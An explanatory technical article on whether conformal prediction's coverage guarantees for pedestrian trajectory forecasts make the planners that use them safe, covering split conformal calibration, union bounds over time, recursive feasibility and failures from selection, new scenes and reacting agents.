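# Do coverage guarantees for trajectory predictions make the planners that use them safe?

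## Prediction sets, planners and what a coverage guarantee promises

A robot or self-driving vehicle that shares space with people has to choose its motion before it knows how they will move. In most systems, a trajectory predictor, now usually a neural network, takes the recent positions of nearby pedestrians and vehicles (the agents) and forecasts where each one will be over the next few seconds. A separate planner then chooses a path that keeps clear of the forecast positions. The forecasts are nearly always wrong by some distance, so engineers often draw a region around each one, called a prediction set, and make the planner stay out of the whole region.

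Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing the size of such regions from the predictor's past errors. It guarantees that the region contains the agent's true position with a probability at least as high as a level the engineer sets beforehand, say 90%. Statisticians call the probability that the true position falls inside the region coverage, and the probability that it falls outside miscoverage. The guarantee holds even if the predictor is poor, which is much of its appeal to people who build robots around neural networks that are hard to analyse directly. But it applies only to the forecasts, and a collision also depends on what the robot does with them. Roboticists therefore have to ask how far the guarantee still holds once a planner acts on the regions, moves the robot, and changes what it will meet next.

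### A robot crosses a pedestrian's path

A delivery robot is about to cross a square while a pedestrian walks towards its path. After observing her for a few seconds, its predictor has to forecast where she will go in the next few. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell, 2026) uses the usual format for pedestrian data, in which the predictor receives eight positions over 3.2 seconds and forecasts twelve over the following 4.8 seconds. On footage from a university campus, Social-LSTM, a well-known network, missed by 0.76 metres on average over those 4.8 seconds and by 1.45 metres at the end. An error that large can be the difference between passing behind the pedestrian and hitting her.

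The robot could plan the whole crossing at the start and carry it out without looking again, which is called open-loop control. In closed-loop control, it observes the result of each action before choosing the next. The usual closed-loop planner in this field is model predictive control (MPC). At each step, MPC uses the newest forecasts to optimise a short path that keeps the required distance from the pedestrian. The robot carries out only the first step of that path, and then MPC plans again.

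Replanning with new observations helps because forecasts are better for the near future than for the far future. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, ran open-loop and closed-loop planners against the same simulated pedestrians. The average cost, which penalised speed and so roughly the distance travelled, was 414 in open loop and 367.1 in closed loop. In a longer test, with a car at an intersection in the driving simulator CARLA, the open-loop problem had no solution over the full horizon. A planning problem is feasible if at least one plan satisfies all the constraints at a given moment, and an MPC planner's problem can become infeasible when the car is halfway across the road.

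### Ways to draw the region

Many predictors already supply an uncertainty estimate, most often a Gaussian. For each future moment, the network outputs a mean position and a covariance, which together define ellipses around the forecast. In two dimensions, the ellipses at one, two and three standard deviations should contain 39%, 86% and 99% of the true positions. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues found that Social-LSTM's 99% ellipses contained about 82% of the true positions in the ETH street scene, and about 95% and 97% in two other scenes. ETH is a small dataset on which the networks overfit, so 82% is a bad case. They trace part of the problem to the standard training objective, in which one term rewards small covariances and another rewards large ones. A network can lower its loss by improving the mean while the covariance becomes extremely small or large.

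Other predictors generate a handful of possible futures, and the planner avoids those. This suits a pedestrian who might turn either left or right, but it doesn't guarantee that her actual path lies near one of the samples. A more cautious engineer can compute a reachable set, which contains every place the pedestrian could get to under some limit on her speed. If the limit is right, the set is certain to contain her actual position, but it is so large that the robot would never cross. At two metres per second, for example, the set after 4.8 seconds is a circle almost ten metres in radius.

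Most of the guarantees that researchers have proved for learned predictors in this setting are conformal, mostly because conformal prediction requires few assumptions. *CoCoNav* (2026), a paper on robots in crowds, points out that Gaussian and chance-constrained planners (which cap the modelled probability of a collision) are valid only if their model of the errors is valid. Conformal regions need no such model. They work with any predictor, and computing them amounts to sorting a list. Other methods, such as scenario optimization and distributionally robust optimization, also derive guarantees from samples. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a survey for control engineers, compares them with conformal prediction.

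Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues are less keen on conformal prediction because it needs extra held-out data, which pedestrian datasets are rarely large enough to provide, and doesn't improve the predictor's own uncertainty estimates. The objection about data is fair. An engineer can partly address the second by dividing each past error by the spread the network predicted for it and calibrating the ratio. The regions then grow and shrink with the network's estimate, and the conformal step corrects only their overall scale.

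### Split conformal prediction, step by step

Nearly everyone in robotics uses the version called split conformal prediction. The engineer splits the data, using some recordings to train the predictor and holding back others, the calibration data, to measure its errors. Suppose the engineer at the square has held back 19 recordings of pedestrians and wants 90% coverage for the position two seconds ahead. In the usual notation, n = 19 and the permitted miscoverage is α = 0.1.

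1. Run the predictor on each of the 19 recordings and measure the distance between the forecast position and the true one.
2. Sort the 19 distances from smallest to largest.
3. Take as the radius the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and the brackets mean "round up". Here 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the radius is the 18th smallest error.
4. For a new pedestrian, draw a disc of that radius around the forecast.

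If the three largest errors were 0.9, 1.1 and 1.6 metres, the disc would have a radius of 1.1 metres.

This works because the new pedestrian's error can be ranked with the 19 calibration errors. If nothing distinguishes her from the other 19 pedestrians, her error is equally likely to take any rank from first to twentieth. It falls within the radius exactly when its rank is 18 or lower, which has probability 18/20, or 90%. Ties can only raise that probability. The argument doesn't depend on the predictor's quality. A bad predictor makes large errors in calibration and so gets a large disc.

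Because the formula uses n + 1, a finite radius needs at least (1 − α)/α recordings, which is nine for 90% coverage, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. With eight recordings and a 90% target, the radius would have to be the ninth smallest of eight errors, which doesn't exist, so the only valid radius is infinite. If there are no ties, coverage exceeds its target by at most 1/(n + 1).

The precise form of "nothing distinguishes her from the others" is exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration cases and the new case doesn't change their joint distribution. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) show in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that this condition is weaker than independence. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy it, and so do draws without replacement from a fixed collection. Successive moments of a single walk generally do not, because a predictor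 that has just made a large error about a pedestrian may well make another half a second later. Lindemann and colleagues therefore treat each whole trajectory as one calibration case.

A moving robot can break exchangeability. If the engineer filmed the 19 pedestrians on an empty square and the new pedestrian can see a robot coming, her case is no longer exchangeable with theirs.

### What the 90% is an average over

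The 90% in the worked example is called marginal coverage because it averages over both the new pedestrian and the 19 recordings that the engineer happened to collect. Lindemann and colleagues explain in their survey that, for robots, a guarantee of this kind holds on average over runs and does not apply to any individual run.

An engineer normally calibrates once and then ships the robot, so what matters is the coverage obtained with that particular calibration set. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) describes this realised coverage as one draw from a probability distribution. Marginal validity constrains only the distribution's mean. For independent data without ties, the distribution is known exactly, and with n = 19 and α = 0.1 it is Beta(18, 2), which has a mean of 0.9 and a wide spread. Under this distribution, about 42% of calibration sets give a disc that covers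 fewer than 90% of future pedestrians, and about 8% give one that covers fewer than 80%. More calibration data narrows the spread. According to Angelopoulos and Bates's tutorial, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), realised coverage is typically between 88% and 92% with a thousand calibration cases.

An engineer who wants more certainty that a particular calibration set will give the target coverage can use a larger radius. One simple correction in the survey by Lindemann and colleagues adds √(ln(1/β)/2n) to the target level, where n is the number of recordings and β is the tolerated chance of an unlucky calibration set. With a thousand recordings and β = 0.05, that means using roughly the 94th percentile of the errors instead of the 90th. With 19 recordings, no correction can provide that much certainty, because even a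 radius equal to the largest error covers fewer than 90% of future pedestrians for about one calibration set in seven. These calculations require independent data, whereas the marginal guarantee requires only exchangeability.

Conditional coverage is coverage within a particular kind of scene, and when the concern is safety, it is probably what people take "90%" to mean. In the tutorial's example, group A makes up 90% of cases and group B 10%, and the prediction sets always contain the truth for group A and never for group B. Marginal coverage is still 90%, which meets the guarantee.

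If the groups are few and the robot can tell them apart, the problem is easy to fix. The engineer computes a separate radius for each group, such as pedestrians walking along the kerb and pedestrians standing at it, so that each has its own 90% guarantee. Each group needs its own calibration data. But engineers can't get a useful guarantee of this kind for every exact scene, described by continuous quantities such as positions and speeds. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that any method that gave this guarantee for all possible distributions would have to return regions of infinite expected size. Intuitively, an exact scene almost never recurs, so no finite set of recordings can rule out that people behave strangely in that one scene. In practice, engineers therefore need to measure conditional coverage, and *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) discusses how.

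### From one forecast to a safe crossing

Papers on safe planning do not always distinguish between three probabilities. The coverage of one prediction is the probability that the pedestrian is inside the disc at one future moment. The coverage of an episode is the probability that she is inside every disc from the start of the crossing to the end. The probability of a safe episode is the probability that the robot keeps its required distance from her throughout.

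High coverage for each prediction does not guarantee high coverage for the whole episode. Suppose the crossing takes 20 steps, with a new disc at each step and 90% coverage for each disc. If the misses were independent, all 20 discs would contain the pedestrian on about 12% of crossings. If the misses all fell on the same few erratic pedestrians, the figure could be as high as 90%. It could also be zero, since two misses in every crossing would still average 90% coverage per disc. An engineer who wants episode coverage has to calibrate for it directly or require much higher coverage for each disc.

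Whether episode coverage ensures safety depends on the planner. Suppose the robot must stay at least half a metre from the pedestrian, and the planner adds the disc's radius of 1.1 metres to that distance. The robot then stays at least 1.6 metres from the forecast point, so it is at least half a metre from her wherever she stands inside the disc. Simeone (2026) gives the general form of this argument in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*. If the decision-maker prepares for the worst case in the set, the outcome is at least that good whenever the set contains the truth. The probability of an acceptable outcome is therefore at least the coverage.

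The implication doesn't hold in reverse, because a pedestrian can leave the disc without being hit. Suppose the robot plans to pass behind her, but she speeds up to catch a bus and is 1.6 metres ahead of the forecast, well outside the disc. That counts as a miss, but it leaves the robot more room than it planned for. Because misses like this are harmless, a robot can be much safer than its coverage figure indicates.

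A planner can also be less safe than its coverage figure suggests. Suppose nine pedestrians in ten stay out of the robot's path and the tenth turns and steps straight across it. If the discs always contain the first nine and never the tenth, as in the tutorial's two groups, average coverage is 90% and the guarantee holds, but every miss falls in the one kind of scene where the robot needed the disc. A closed-loop planner may still detect the turn and brake, but whether the robot stops in time depends on its speed and brakes, which the coverage figure doesn't measure. Even a correct disc doesn't help if the robot is already moving too fast to stay out of it, because then no feasible plan exists.

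Lindemann and colleagues measured all three quantities across two simulations. In the first, with three pedestrians and a 95% target for the whole episode, 498 of 500 test trajectories stayed inside every region predicted at the start. In the second, at a CARLA intersection, 99.985% of the one-step predictions fell inside their regions, where the theory required 99.83%. The car violated its distance constraint in one of 100 runs, where the theory allowed five. A true failure rate of 5% would produce a result that good less than 4% of the time, so the test is decent evidence that the car met its target. The one violation may not have come from a missed prediction, because the planner could relax the distance constraint, with a penalty, when it could not otherwise find a plan.

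The pedestrians in the tests followed trajectories that the team had collected beforehand. This matches the proof's assumption that the robot's actions don't change how the agents move. Lindemann and colleagues think this assumption is approximately right for a car that drives conservatively, but say it could fail if a robot comes too close to a pedestrian.

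## Proofs for agents that do not react to the planner

Safety is easiest to prove when pedestrians walk as they would have without the robot. Lindemann and colleagues proved for this case that a planner can keep its required distance through a whole episode with a probability the engineer chooses. They posted the proof in 2022 and published it in 2023, and several later papers reuse its steps. The proof is short, and going through it shows where each assumption is used.

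### From past errors to a safe episode

The robot has T time steps to finish its task, and the engineer picks δ, the maximum acceptable probability that a safety violation occurs at any of them. A violation means breaking the constraint c(x, Y) ≥ 0, where x is the robot's state and Y is the positions of all the agents. If the robot must stay at least half a metre from a pedestrian, c is the distance between them minus 0.5.

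Split conformal prediction gives a radius for one forecast at one moment. An episode of 20 steps needs 20 radii that all hold at once. Lindemann and colleagues get them from the union bound, the rule that the probability of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities. They divide the tolerated failure probability δ equally among the T steps. With δ = 0.05 and T = 20, each step may miss with probability at most 0.0025, so the probability of a miss anywhere in the episode is at most 20 × 0.0025 = 0.05. The bound holds however the misses are related, so it applies even though errors within one walk tend to occur together.

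The stricter target for each step requires more calibration data. A finite radius at 99.75% coverage needs at least 0.9975/0.0025 = 399 calibration trajectories, whereas 95% coverage needs 19. Lindemann and colleagues had 2,000 in their first simulation, so the radius for each step was the 1,996th smallest error (2,001 × 0.9975 = 1,995.9975, rounded up). For a single step at 95%, it would have been the 1,901st. When a scene has several pedestrians, they use the largest error among them as that step's error, so the same radius applies to every pedestrian.

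The planner adds the radius to the distance it must keep, which control engineers call constraint tightening. In general form, it requires c(x, Ŷ) ≥ L × C, where Ŷ is the forecast, C is the radius and L is the Lipschitz constant of c, a limit on how much c can change when an agent's position changes by one metre. For a distance constraint L is 1, and the rule reduces to the sum in the earlier example, half a metre plus 1.1 metres. Now suppose the true position is within C of the forecast. Then

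c(x, Y) ≥ c(x, Ŷ) − L‖Y − Ŷ‖ ≥ L × C − L × C = 0,

so the robot satisfies the real constraint as well as the tightened one. The same inequality works at every step of an episode in which all the regions hold, and the union bound puts the probability of such an episode at 1 − δ or more. Statistics carries the proof as far as episode coverage, and the step from there to safety is plain geometry.

### Why replanning needs only the next forecast

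An open-loop planner checks the robot's position at step 20 against a forecast made at time zero, so the open-loop theorem requires every region in that forecast, from step 1 to step 20, to contain the agents' true positions. The regions for later steps are large and may leave the robot no path.

Under MPC the robot carries out only the first step of each plan, so each position it occupies has passed a check against a region computed one step earlier. The closed-loop theorem requires only these one-step regions to hold, not those for longer forecasts. One step lasted an eighth of a second in the first simulation and half a second in CARLA.

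In their survey, Lindemann and colleagues point out that this permits greedy planning. The planner can look only a short way ahead, or it can use the small one-step radii for the later parts of its path too, since it will redraw those regions before the robot gets there. The guarantee holds either way, provided that the planner finds a feasible plan at every step. The theorem assumes this, but a robot that looks half a second ahead can enter a gap that two people are closing and meet its constraint at every step until no feasible plan remains.

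The constraint also applies only at the sampled moments. A car moving at five metres per second travels 2.5 metres between half-second steps, and the theorem does not limit how close the car comes to a pedestrian in between.

### What must be true of the agents and the robot

The proof assumes that the robot's actions don't change how the agents move.

The recordings must also be independent samples from the same distribution as the new episode. That distribution covers the whole scene. In the CARLA test, the scene was one intersection with four pedestrians, who had random starting points, goals and walking speeds. A guarantee calibrated there applies to that intersection with four pedestrians. Lindemann and colleagues list an arbitrary number of agents as future work. Within a trajectory, however, positions may depend on one another in any way.

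The proof also assumes that the robot's motion is an exact function of its state and the chosen control, with no noise. If a wheel slips and the robot ends up ten centimetres from its planned position, the planner has checked the tightened constraint at a position the robot never reached. An engineer who knows a limit on such errors can add it to the margin. For errors without a known limit, *Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems* (2025) calibrates regions around the robot's own path and proves that the constraints hold jointly over time with the chosen probability. That theorem covers linear systems with noisy motion but includes no moving agents, so it addresses the noise missing from the pedestrian proof but does not replace that proof.

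Finally, the step from coverage to safety requires the planner to satisfy the tightened constraint every time, and some planners do not guarantee this. *Conformal Predictive Safety Filter for RL Controllers in Dynamic Environments* (Strawn, Ayanian and Lindemann, 2023) starts with controllers that steer around other agents, including one trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). It adds a second neural network that adjusts the controller's actions to stay out of conformal regions. The paper uses the same division of δ by T and the same assumption about agents, but it trains the network with the constraint as a penalty in its objective, so the network can still break the constraint in scenes where that training was not enough. In simulation, the filter cut the learned controller's collisions by 80% and a more cautious controller's failures to arrive in time by 67%.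 These are good results, but they do not turn the coverage guarantee into a safety guarantee.

### The original simulations

The first simulation used ORCA, a crowd simulator in which each pedestrian steers to avoid the others. The team collected 4,500 trajectories and used 2,000 to train the predictor, 2,000 for calibration and 500 for testing. The earlier figure of 498 covered trajectories out of 500 measures episode coverage for the open-loop theorem. Lindemann and colleagues illustrate safety in these scenes with one test trajectory, in which both planners avoid the pedestrians with the required distance set to zero.

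The union bound is overly cautious here because misses evidently cluster in a few unusual walks, and the bound counts each of those walks many times. In the test, 2 of 500 episodes (0.4%) contained a miss. With 0.25% miscoverage per step, about 4.9% of episodes would contain a miss if misses at different steps were independent, and the union bound would then be only slightly conservative. If every miss fell on the same few trajectories, the figure would be 0.25%.

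Lindemann and colleagues ran their planner 100 times in CARLA and saw one violation. They take this as confirmation of the closed-loop theorem, which allows five, but the theorem as stated doesn't cover the planner they ran, because they changed the method in three ways that weaken its guarantee. First, each run lasted 60 steps, so the union bound required dividing δ by 60. They had only 1,500 calibration trajectories and divided it by 30, which replaced the largest of the 1,500 errors with the second largest and raised the limit to ten violations in 100 runs. Second, for each look-ahead they used the smallest radius found at any time in the episode, which is too small at the other times. Third, they let the planner break the constraint at a penalty, because their simple model of the car didn't match CARLA's. One violation in 100 runs is still a good record for this planner at this intersection,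 even against a limit of ten.

The pedestrians in both tests were recordings, so they could not make way for the robot or car, or be startled by it. The ORCA pedestrians avoided one another but could not react to the robot, because the team generated their paths without it in the scene.

### When no plan is feasible

Suppose two pedestrians stand three metres apart and the robot wants to pass between them. With a radius of 1.1 metres and a required distance of half a metre, it must stay 1.6 metres from each forecast position, so it would need a gap of 3.2 metres. The actual gap is wide enough to pass through safely, but the tightened constraints rule it out. In a crowd they can rule out every gap at once, and the robot stops or creeps although people could get through easily. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. Strawn and colleagues describe it as predicted paths that are too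 cautious, or wrong, blocking the robot's way and possibly deadlocking everyone.

When the optimisation has no solution, the robot needs a fallback. It can reasonably stop on a pavement, but stopping halfway across a road is a poor choice. The CARLA planner used slack variables, which measure how far a plan breaks a constraint and are penalised in the objective, so that a plan nearly always exists. But at any step where the slack is above zero, the robot is closer to the forecast than the proof allows, and coverage no longer implies safety.

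When a planner finds no solution, another common choice is to repeat the last feasible control. In *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline*, Xu, Park and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 encounters between two vehicles at a four-way intersection without signals. One of their planners used Gaussian error estimates to add about 2.3 standard deviations to the required clearance at each step. The errors accumulated along the forecast until the required clearance exceeded the width of the lane, and the planner found no solution in 14.2% of its planning cycles. It then repeated the last feasible control, which Xu and colleagues give as the main reason the car collided in ten trials. In another 32 trials, the car froze and never reached its goal.

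This planner was Gaussian, so its failures are not evidence against conformal prediction itself. But a conformal radius enters the constraint in the same way, and a union bound over many steps makes that radius larger.

A planner can also lower the confidence level until it finds a feasible plan. Liang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction*, tune the level automatically so that a trajectory stays feasible. This avoids leaving the planner without a plan and, unlike a slack variable, expresses the relaxation as a probability. But the planner then gives up coverage in the scenes that are crowded or hard to predict, so an engineer who wanted 95% in every scene has to accept whatever level the tightest scene permits.

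Many safety theorems assume, rather than prove, some of the conditions that safety depends on. *Heterogeneous Predictor-based Risk-Aware Planning with Conformal Prediction in Dense, Uncertain Environments* (2025) assigns accurate, computationally intensive predictors to dangerous obstacles and simpler ones to the rest. Its theorem assumes that the planning problem is feasible and that all the obstacles considered stay inside their predicted regions simultaneously. The planner drops obstacles of negligible estimated risk from its constraints, so the theorem does not rule out collisions with them.

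### Proofs that a plan will still exist

Control theorists call a planner recursively feasible if a plan at the first step guarantees a plan at every later step. The standard proof for fixed obstacles takes the previous plan, removes the step the robot has just carried out, and appends a step that keeps the robot in some safe final region. If the constraints haven't changed, this shifted plan still satisfies them, so a plan exists. *Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems* uses this argument, which works because the regions are fixed before the robot starts.

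The argument fails for forecasts of moving agents because a new observation moves the disc, which may then overlap the old plan. In their survey, Lindemann and colleagues call a full solution an open problem, although a partial solution exists for missions with a fixed end.

*Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (Stamouli, Lindemann and Pappas, 2024) presents a planner that always plans to the end of the mission, so its horizon shrinks as time passes. The planner also keeps every prediction region it has computed. For example, it might compute a region for the pedestrian's position at step 20 when it is at step 0, and another for the same moment when it is at step 2. If both regions are valid, the pedestrian will be in their overlap, so the robot's planned position for step 20 needs to be safe with respect to only one of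 them. A new region can therefore add to the positions the robot is allowed but never remove any, and the old plan remains allowed. If there is a feasible plan at the first step, the theorem guarantees a feasible plan at every later step and a safe episode with probability at least 1 − δ.

The proof works only if the prediction regions are jointly valid for every pair of times, where a pair consists of the time a forecast is made and the later time it predicts. A mission of 20 steps has 210 such pairs. With δ = 0.1, a union bound over all of them would need at least 2,099 calibration trajectories, and Stamouli and colleagues had 610. They instead calibrated a single number per trajectory, its largest rescaled error across all the pairs.

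They compared the two planners in detail on one simulated episode with three ORCA pedestrians. At step 2, the planner of Lindemann and colleagues received a new forecast that put the robot's destination inside an unsafe area, and it had no feasible plan from then on. The new planner still had the region from step 0, in which the destination was safe, so it could continue. This episode shows that the original planner can fail this way, but a single episode is not enough to estimate how often it does.

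In the episodes that the guarantee excludes, a pedestrian may leave her old region. The newest forecast may then correctly show her heading for the robot's planned position, while the old region still allows the robot to go there, so the planner can return a feasible plan that is unsafe. How much this matters depends on what else would make the robot brake. The method also needs a known end time, so it suits a single crossing better than a full day of operation.

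*OcclusionCBF* (2026) uses a backup policy to handle obstacles hidden from the robot's view. Its optimisation has a solution at every recoverable state, meaning every state from which the backup can still keep the robot safe, and the controls it chooses keep the robot in recoverable states. The robot therefore avoids hidden obstacles as long as the prediction of occupied space covers their motion. However, a new prediction can abruptly change which states are recoverable. The theorem assumes that the robot's state is recoverable under the new prediction when it arrives, which is the hardest part of the feasibility problem.

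Xu and colleagues avoid the difficulty by changing the planner's problem. Before planning, their system estimates the probability of a collision under the other vehicle's most likely manoeuvre. If that probability exceeds 1%, the system removes the area that vehicle would sweep through from the lane and gives the planner the remaining rectangle. Because a rectangle is convex, a straight path from the car to any goal inside it stays within the rectangle, but whether a fast car can brake before the edge also depends on its brakes. In the same 100 encounters, this system always had a solution and never collided, which is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3%.

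Their ablation tests show that a planner can always find a solution and still be dangerous if the region it plans in is wrong. When they replaced the estimate of the other driver's intention with a random guess, the planner still found a solution in every cycle, but the car collided in 29 of 100 trials. A planner that ignored forecast uncertainty and assumed constant velocity also always found a solution, and it collided in 36.

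### Removing caution that the guarantee does not need

Large regions cause much of the infeasibility, and part of their size comes from the union bound. In their survey, Lindemann and colleagues replace the bound with a joint score over time. For each calibration trajectory, they divide the error at each step by a scale, which is a typical large error for that step, and keep only the largest ratio. They then multiply the conformal quantile of these largest ratios by each step's scale to get that step's radius. Without the scaling, the last steps, where errors are largest, would set the radius for every step. The scales must come from separate data, and 50 extra trajectories were enough in their example.

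The engineer now asks for 95% coverage once instead of 99.75% at each of 20 steps, so the minimum number of calibration trajectories falls from 399 to 19. The survey compares the methods on ORCA pedestrians with 596 calibration trajectories, repeating the experiment 500 times. The union bound gave average episode coverage of 0.994 against a target of 0.95, while the joint score gave 0.946 with smaller regions. With 596 trajectories, the union bound has to use the largest error at every step, so one unusual trajectory can determine the radius at a step. A more elaborate method for choosing the scales made the regions smaller still at the same coverage, but took about 0.08 seconds to compute instead of 0.0002.

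Stamouli and colleagues saw a smaller gain. With a target of 90%, their regions contained 973 of 1,000 test trajectories, compared with 984 for those of Lindemann and colleagues. The 973 is higher than expected, since a joint score calibrated on 610 trajectories should cover close to 900. The count may have included only some of the 210 regions, which would explain the difference.

A joint score removes the waste between steps, but the planner still prepares for every position in each region, including harmless ones. Coverage is sufficient for safety but not necessary, since some misses do no harm. *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* (Bao, Min and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a method, Directed Inclusion Safety Calibration (DISC), that calibrates the set of plans.

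The engineer first indexes sets of plans by a caution level λ, so that raising λ only removes plans. For each calibration recording, DISC finds the lowest λ at which every remaining plan would have been safe, given what the agent actually did. It then sets λ to the usual conformal quantile of these levels. If the new scene is exchangeable with the recordings, the same ranking argument as before shows that the remaining plans are all safe with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the permitted failure rate.

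When the robot in the earlier example passes behind a pedestrian, the only dangerous forecast error is one where she lags behind her predicted position, but a position radius leaves the same margin in case she gets ahead of it. DISC assigns a recording a high level only if the pedestrian lagged. If errors along her path are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, 90% coverage of her position requires a margin of 0.82 metres, while 90% safety for plans that pass behind her requires 0.64 metres.

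Bao and colleagues prove that the DISC plan set always contains the set that position calibration would give, as long as both start from the same family of regions. If a prediction set contains the true trajectory, every plan that is safe for the whole set is safe for that trajectory. The level that DISC assigns to a recording therefore can't exceed the level needed to cover the trajectory.

In Bao and colleagues' simulated driving test, a vehicle chooses the shape of a detour around an obstacle that moves for ten steps. When the vehicle had to keep a minimum distance at every step, with a 90% target, calibration on position left no plan in any trial. DISC returned usable plans more often than the baselines, and its safety rate stayed near the target. An empty set of plans satisfies the guarantee trivially, so safety rate alone is a poor way to compare these methods. The test favours DISC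 somewhat, because the obstacle makes rare, large excursions that often pose no danger to the vehicle, and DISC ignores misses of that kind. The vehicle chose its whole path once, without replanning, so the result applies more directly to open-loop planning than to MPC.

Being less cautious also leaves a smaller safety margin. The robots in the older tests failed less often than their targets allowed, partly because their methods guarded against harmless misses and counted the same bad walk at many steps. DISC brings the probability that the set contains an unsafe plan close to α. The robot may still choose a safe plan from such a set, but a planner that minimises cost tends to choose plans near the edge, where the unsafe ones are. An engineer who sets α to 5% should be prepared for a failure rate near 5%, and for a higher one if the pedestrians on the street differ from those in the recordings.

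## Where the proofs fail: selection, new scenes and reactions

A guarantee that holds on the recordings can fail on the street because of what the robot does. This can happen in three ways, which are easy to confuse because each can leave coverage below its target. The planner may choose among several prediction sets and tend to choose ones that miss the person's actual path (selection). It may take the robot into kinds of scene that were rare in the calibration data (new scenes). Or people may walk differently because the robot is there (reactions).

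### Selection: choosing the route with the wrong disc

Suppose the robot can cross the square on the left, past pedestrian A, or on the right, past pedestrian B. The engineer has calibrated a separate disc for each pedestrian at 90%. In 100 crossings, A's disc misses in ten and B's misses in ten others. The planner takes whichever route looks clearer. A miss may make a route look clear, because the disc lies off to one side while the pedestrian walks into the robot's path. If every miss is like that, the planner takes the route with the wrong disc in all 20 cases, so miscoverage on the chosen route is 20% instead of 10%. This happens even though neither pedestrian reacts to the robot and the crossings come from the same distribution as the recordings.

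With k routes, miscoverage can reach k × α, up to 100%. Ten routes with 90% discs could mislead the planner every time if no two misses coincide and the planner always takes a route with a wrong disc when there is one. If the planner chooses the same way but the misses are independent, miscoverage is 19% for two routes and 65% for ten. Selection can also lower miscoverage. If the wrong discs lie across routes that the pedestrians never enter, the planner avoids those routes and may never rely on a wrong disc.

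Selection can reduce coverage because the 90% is an average over scenes. If each disc covered 90% of outcomes in every scene, the chosen disc would still cover 90%, however the planner used its observations to choose. Marginal coverage allows misses to be concentrated in particular scenes, and a rule for choosing routes can then select those misses disproportionately often.

The planner of Lindemann and colleagues avoids the problem because it uses one radius for all the pedestrians, calibrated on the largest error among them. Both discs then contain their pedestrians in at least 90 of the 100 crossings. In those 90, any path that stays clear of the discs is safe, however many paths the planner compared. The planner may choose the worst available path in the remaining crossings, but its choice can't raise their number above ten. The drawback is a larger radius. Simeone's general version of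 this argument doesn't depend on the number of possible actions either, but it assumes that the decision-maker can't change the environment, so it doesn't cover pedestrians who react.

A single set limits how often the planner relies on a wrong region, but not how bad the result is when it does. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (Wang and Dobriban, 2026) derives the highest average loss that a coverage guarantee permits, which is the worst loss inside the set plus α times the amount by which the worst loss outside exceeds it. Suppose the loss from crossing now is at most 1 if the pedestrians are in their discs and 1,000 if one of them is not, while the loss from waiting is 5 either way. A planner that considers only the discs will cross, since 1 is less than 5. But with α = 0.1, the average loss from crossing could be as high as 1 + 0.1 × 999 = 100.9, so a planner that accounts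 for misses will wait.

### Coverage for the action the planner takes

Sometimes the engineer can't use one prediction set for every plan, because the outcome depends on the plan. A pedestrian may stop if the robot goes first and walk on if it waits. The predictor then has to produce a set for each action, but the recordings show only what happened after the action the robot took.

Zheng and Jin (2026), in *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions*, distinguish two guarantees for this situation. Let X be the observed scene, Y(a) the outcome if the robot takes action a, and C(X, a) the set for that action. Per-action coverage requires

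P(Y(a) ∈ C(X, a)) ≥ 1 − α for each action a.

Most earlier conformal work on such problems gives this guarantee, but it leaves open whether the set for the chosen action contains what happens next. Policy-coupled coverage requires exactly that:

P(Y(π(X)) ∈ C(X, π(X))) ≥ 1 − α,

where π is the rule that picks the action with the best worst case in its set. The definition is circular, since the sets determine the action and the action determines which outcome they have to contain. The rule also explains why selection is a danger here. A set that wrongly leaves out the bad outcome has an attractive worst case, so the rule tends to choose it.

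Zheng and Jin prove that if a decision-maker knows only that policy-coupled coverage holds, this worst-case rule is the best one for a cautious decision-maker, meaning one who wants the highest benefit obtainable with probability 1 − α. They also prove that using the best prediction sets with policy-coupled coverage does as well as searching directly over all policies. Requiring coverage under every possible policy is stricter, but the best achievable result is the same.

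To obtain the guarantee from finite data, they avoid the circularity by fixing the policy before they calibrate. They train the models on one part of the data and use a second part to choose the action for each scene. From a third part, they keep only the records in which the logged action matches the new policy's, and they weight each record by one over the probability that the old robot would take that action in such a scene. If the old robot went first in one comparable scene in 20, each record of it going first counts 20 times. The method therefore needs logs from a robot that tried every relevant action, at known or estimated rates. Logs from a planner that nearly always waited contain very little data about going first.

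In a simulation with three actions and four outcomes, a method that ignored the action fell slightly below its coverage target. The same method exceeded its target on records of 64,000 customers from an email marketing experiment. So ignoring the action doesn't always push coverage below the target, and neither test shows how large the shortfall would be for a robot. The theory applies only to a single choice from a finite list. With k actions, an engineer could instead calibrate each set at 1 − α/k. For two actions and a 90% target, each set would be calibrated at 95%. But this correction doesn't work for MPC, which optimises over a continuous range of paths and so has no finite k.

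### New scenes: the route determines what the robot meets

Suppose 10% of the calibration scenes are dense crowds, and the predictor's misses all occur there. With 95% coverage overall, the misses make up 5% of all scenes, which is half of the dense ones, so coverage in dense scenes is 50%. A planner that takes the shortest way across a square and spends 40% of its time in dense crowds would get 0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 50% = 80% coverage. This happens even though pedestrians behave as they did during calibration and the predictor is just as accurate in each kind of scene. A planner that goes round the crowds and spends 2% of its time in them would get 99%.

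Whether this can happen depends on what the engineer treats as one calibration case. Lindemann and colleagues treat the whole intersection as one case, and the regions have to contain every pedestrian in it. If the pedestrians don't react to the car, it can drive straight towards the most erratic one without affecting coverage, because the regions already had to contain her. Coverage can fail when a case is something the robot comes across, such as a pedestrian within sensor range or a short stretch of a long journey.

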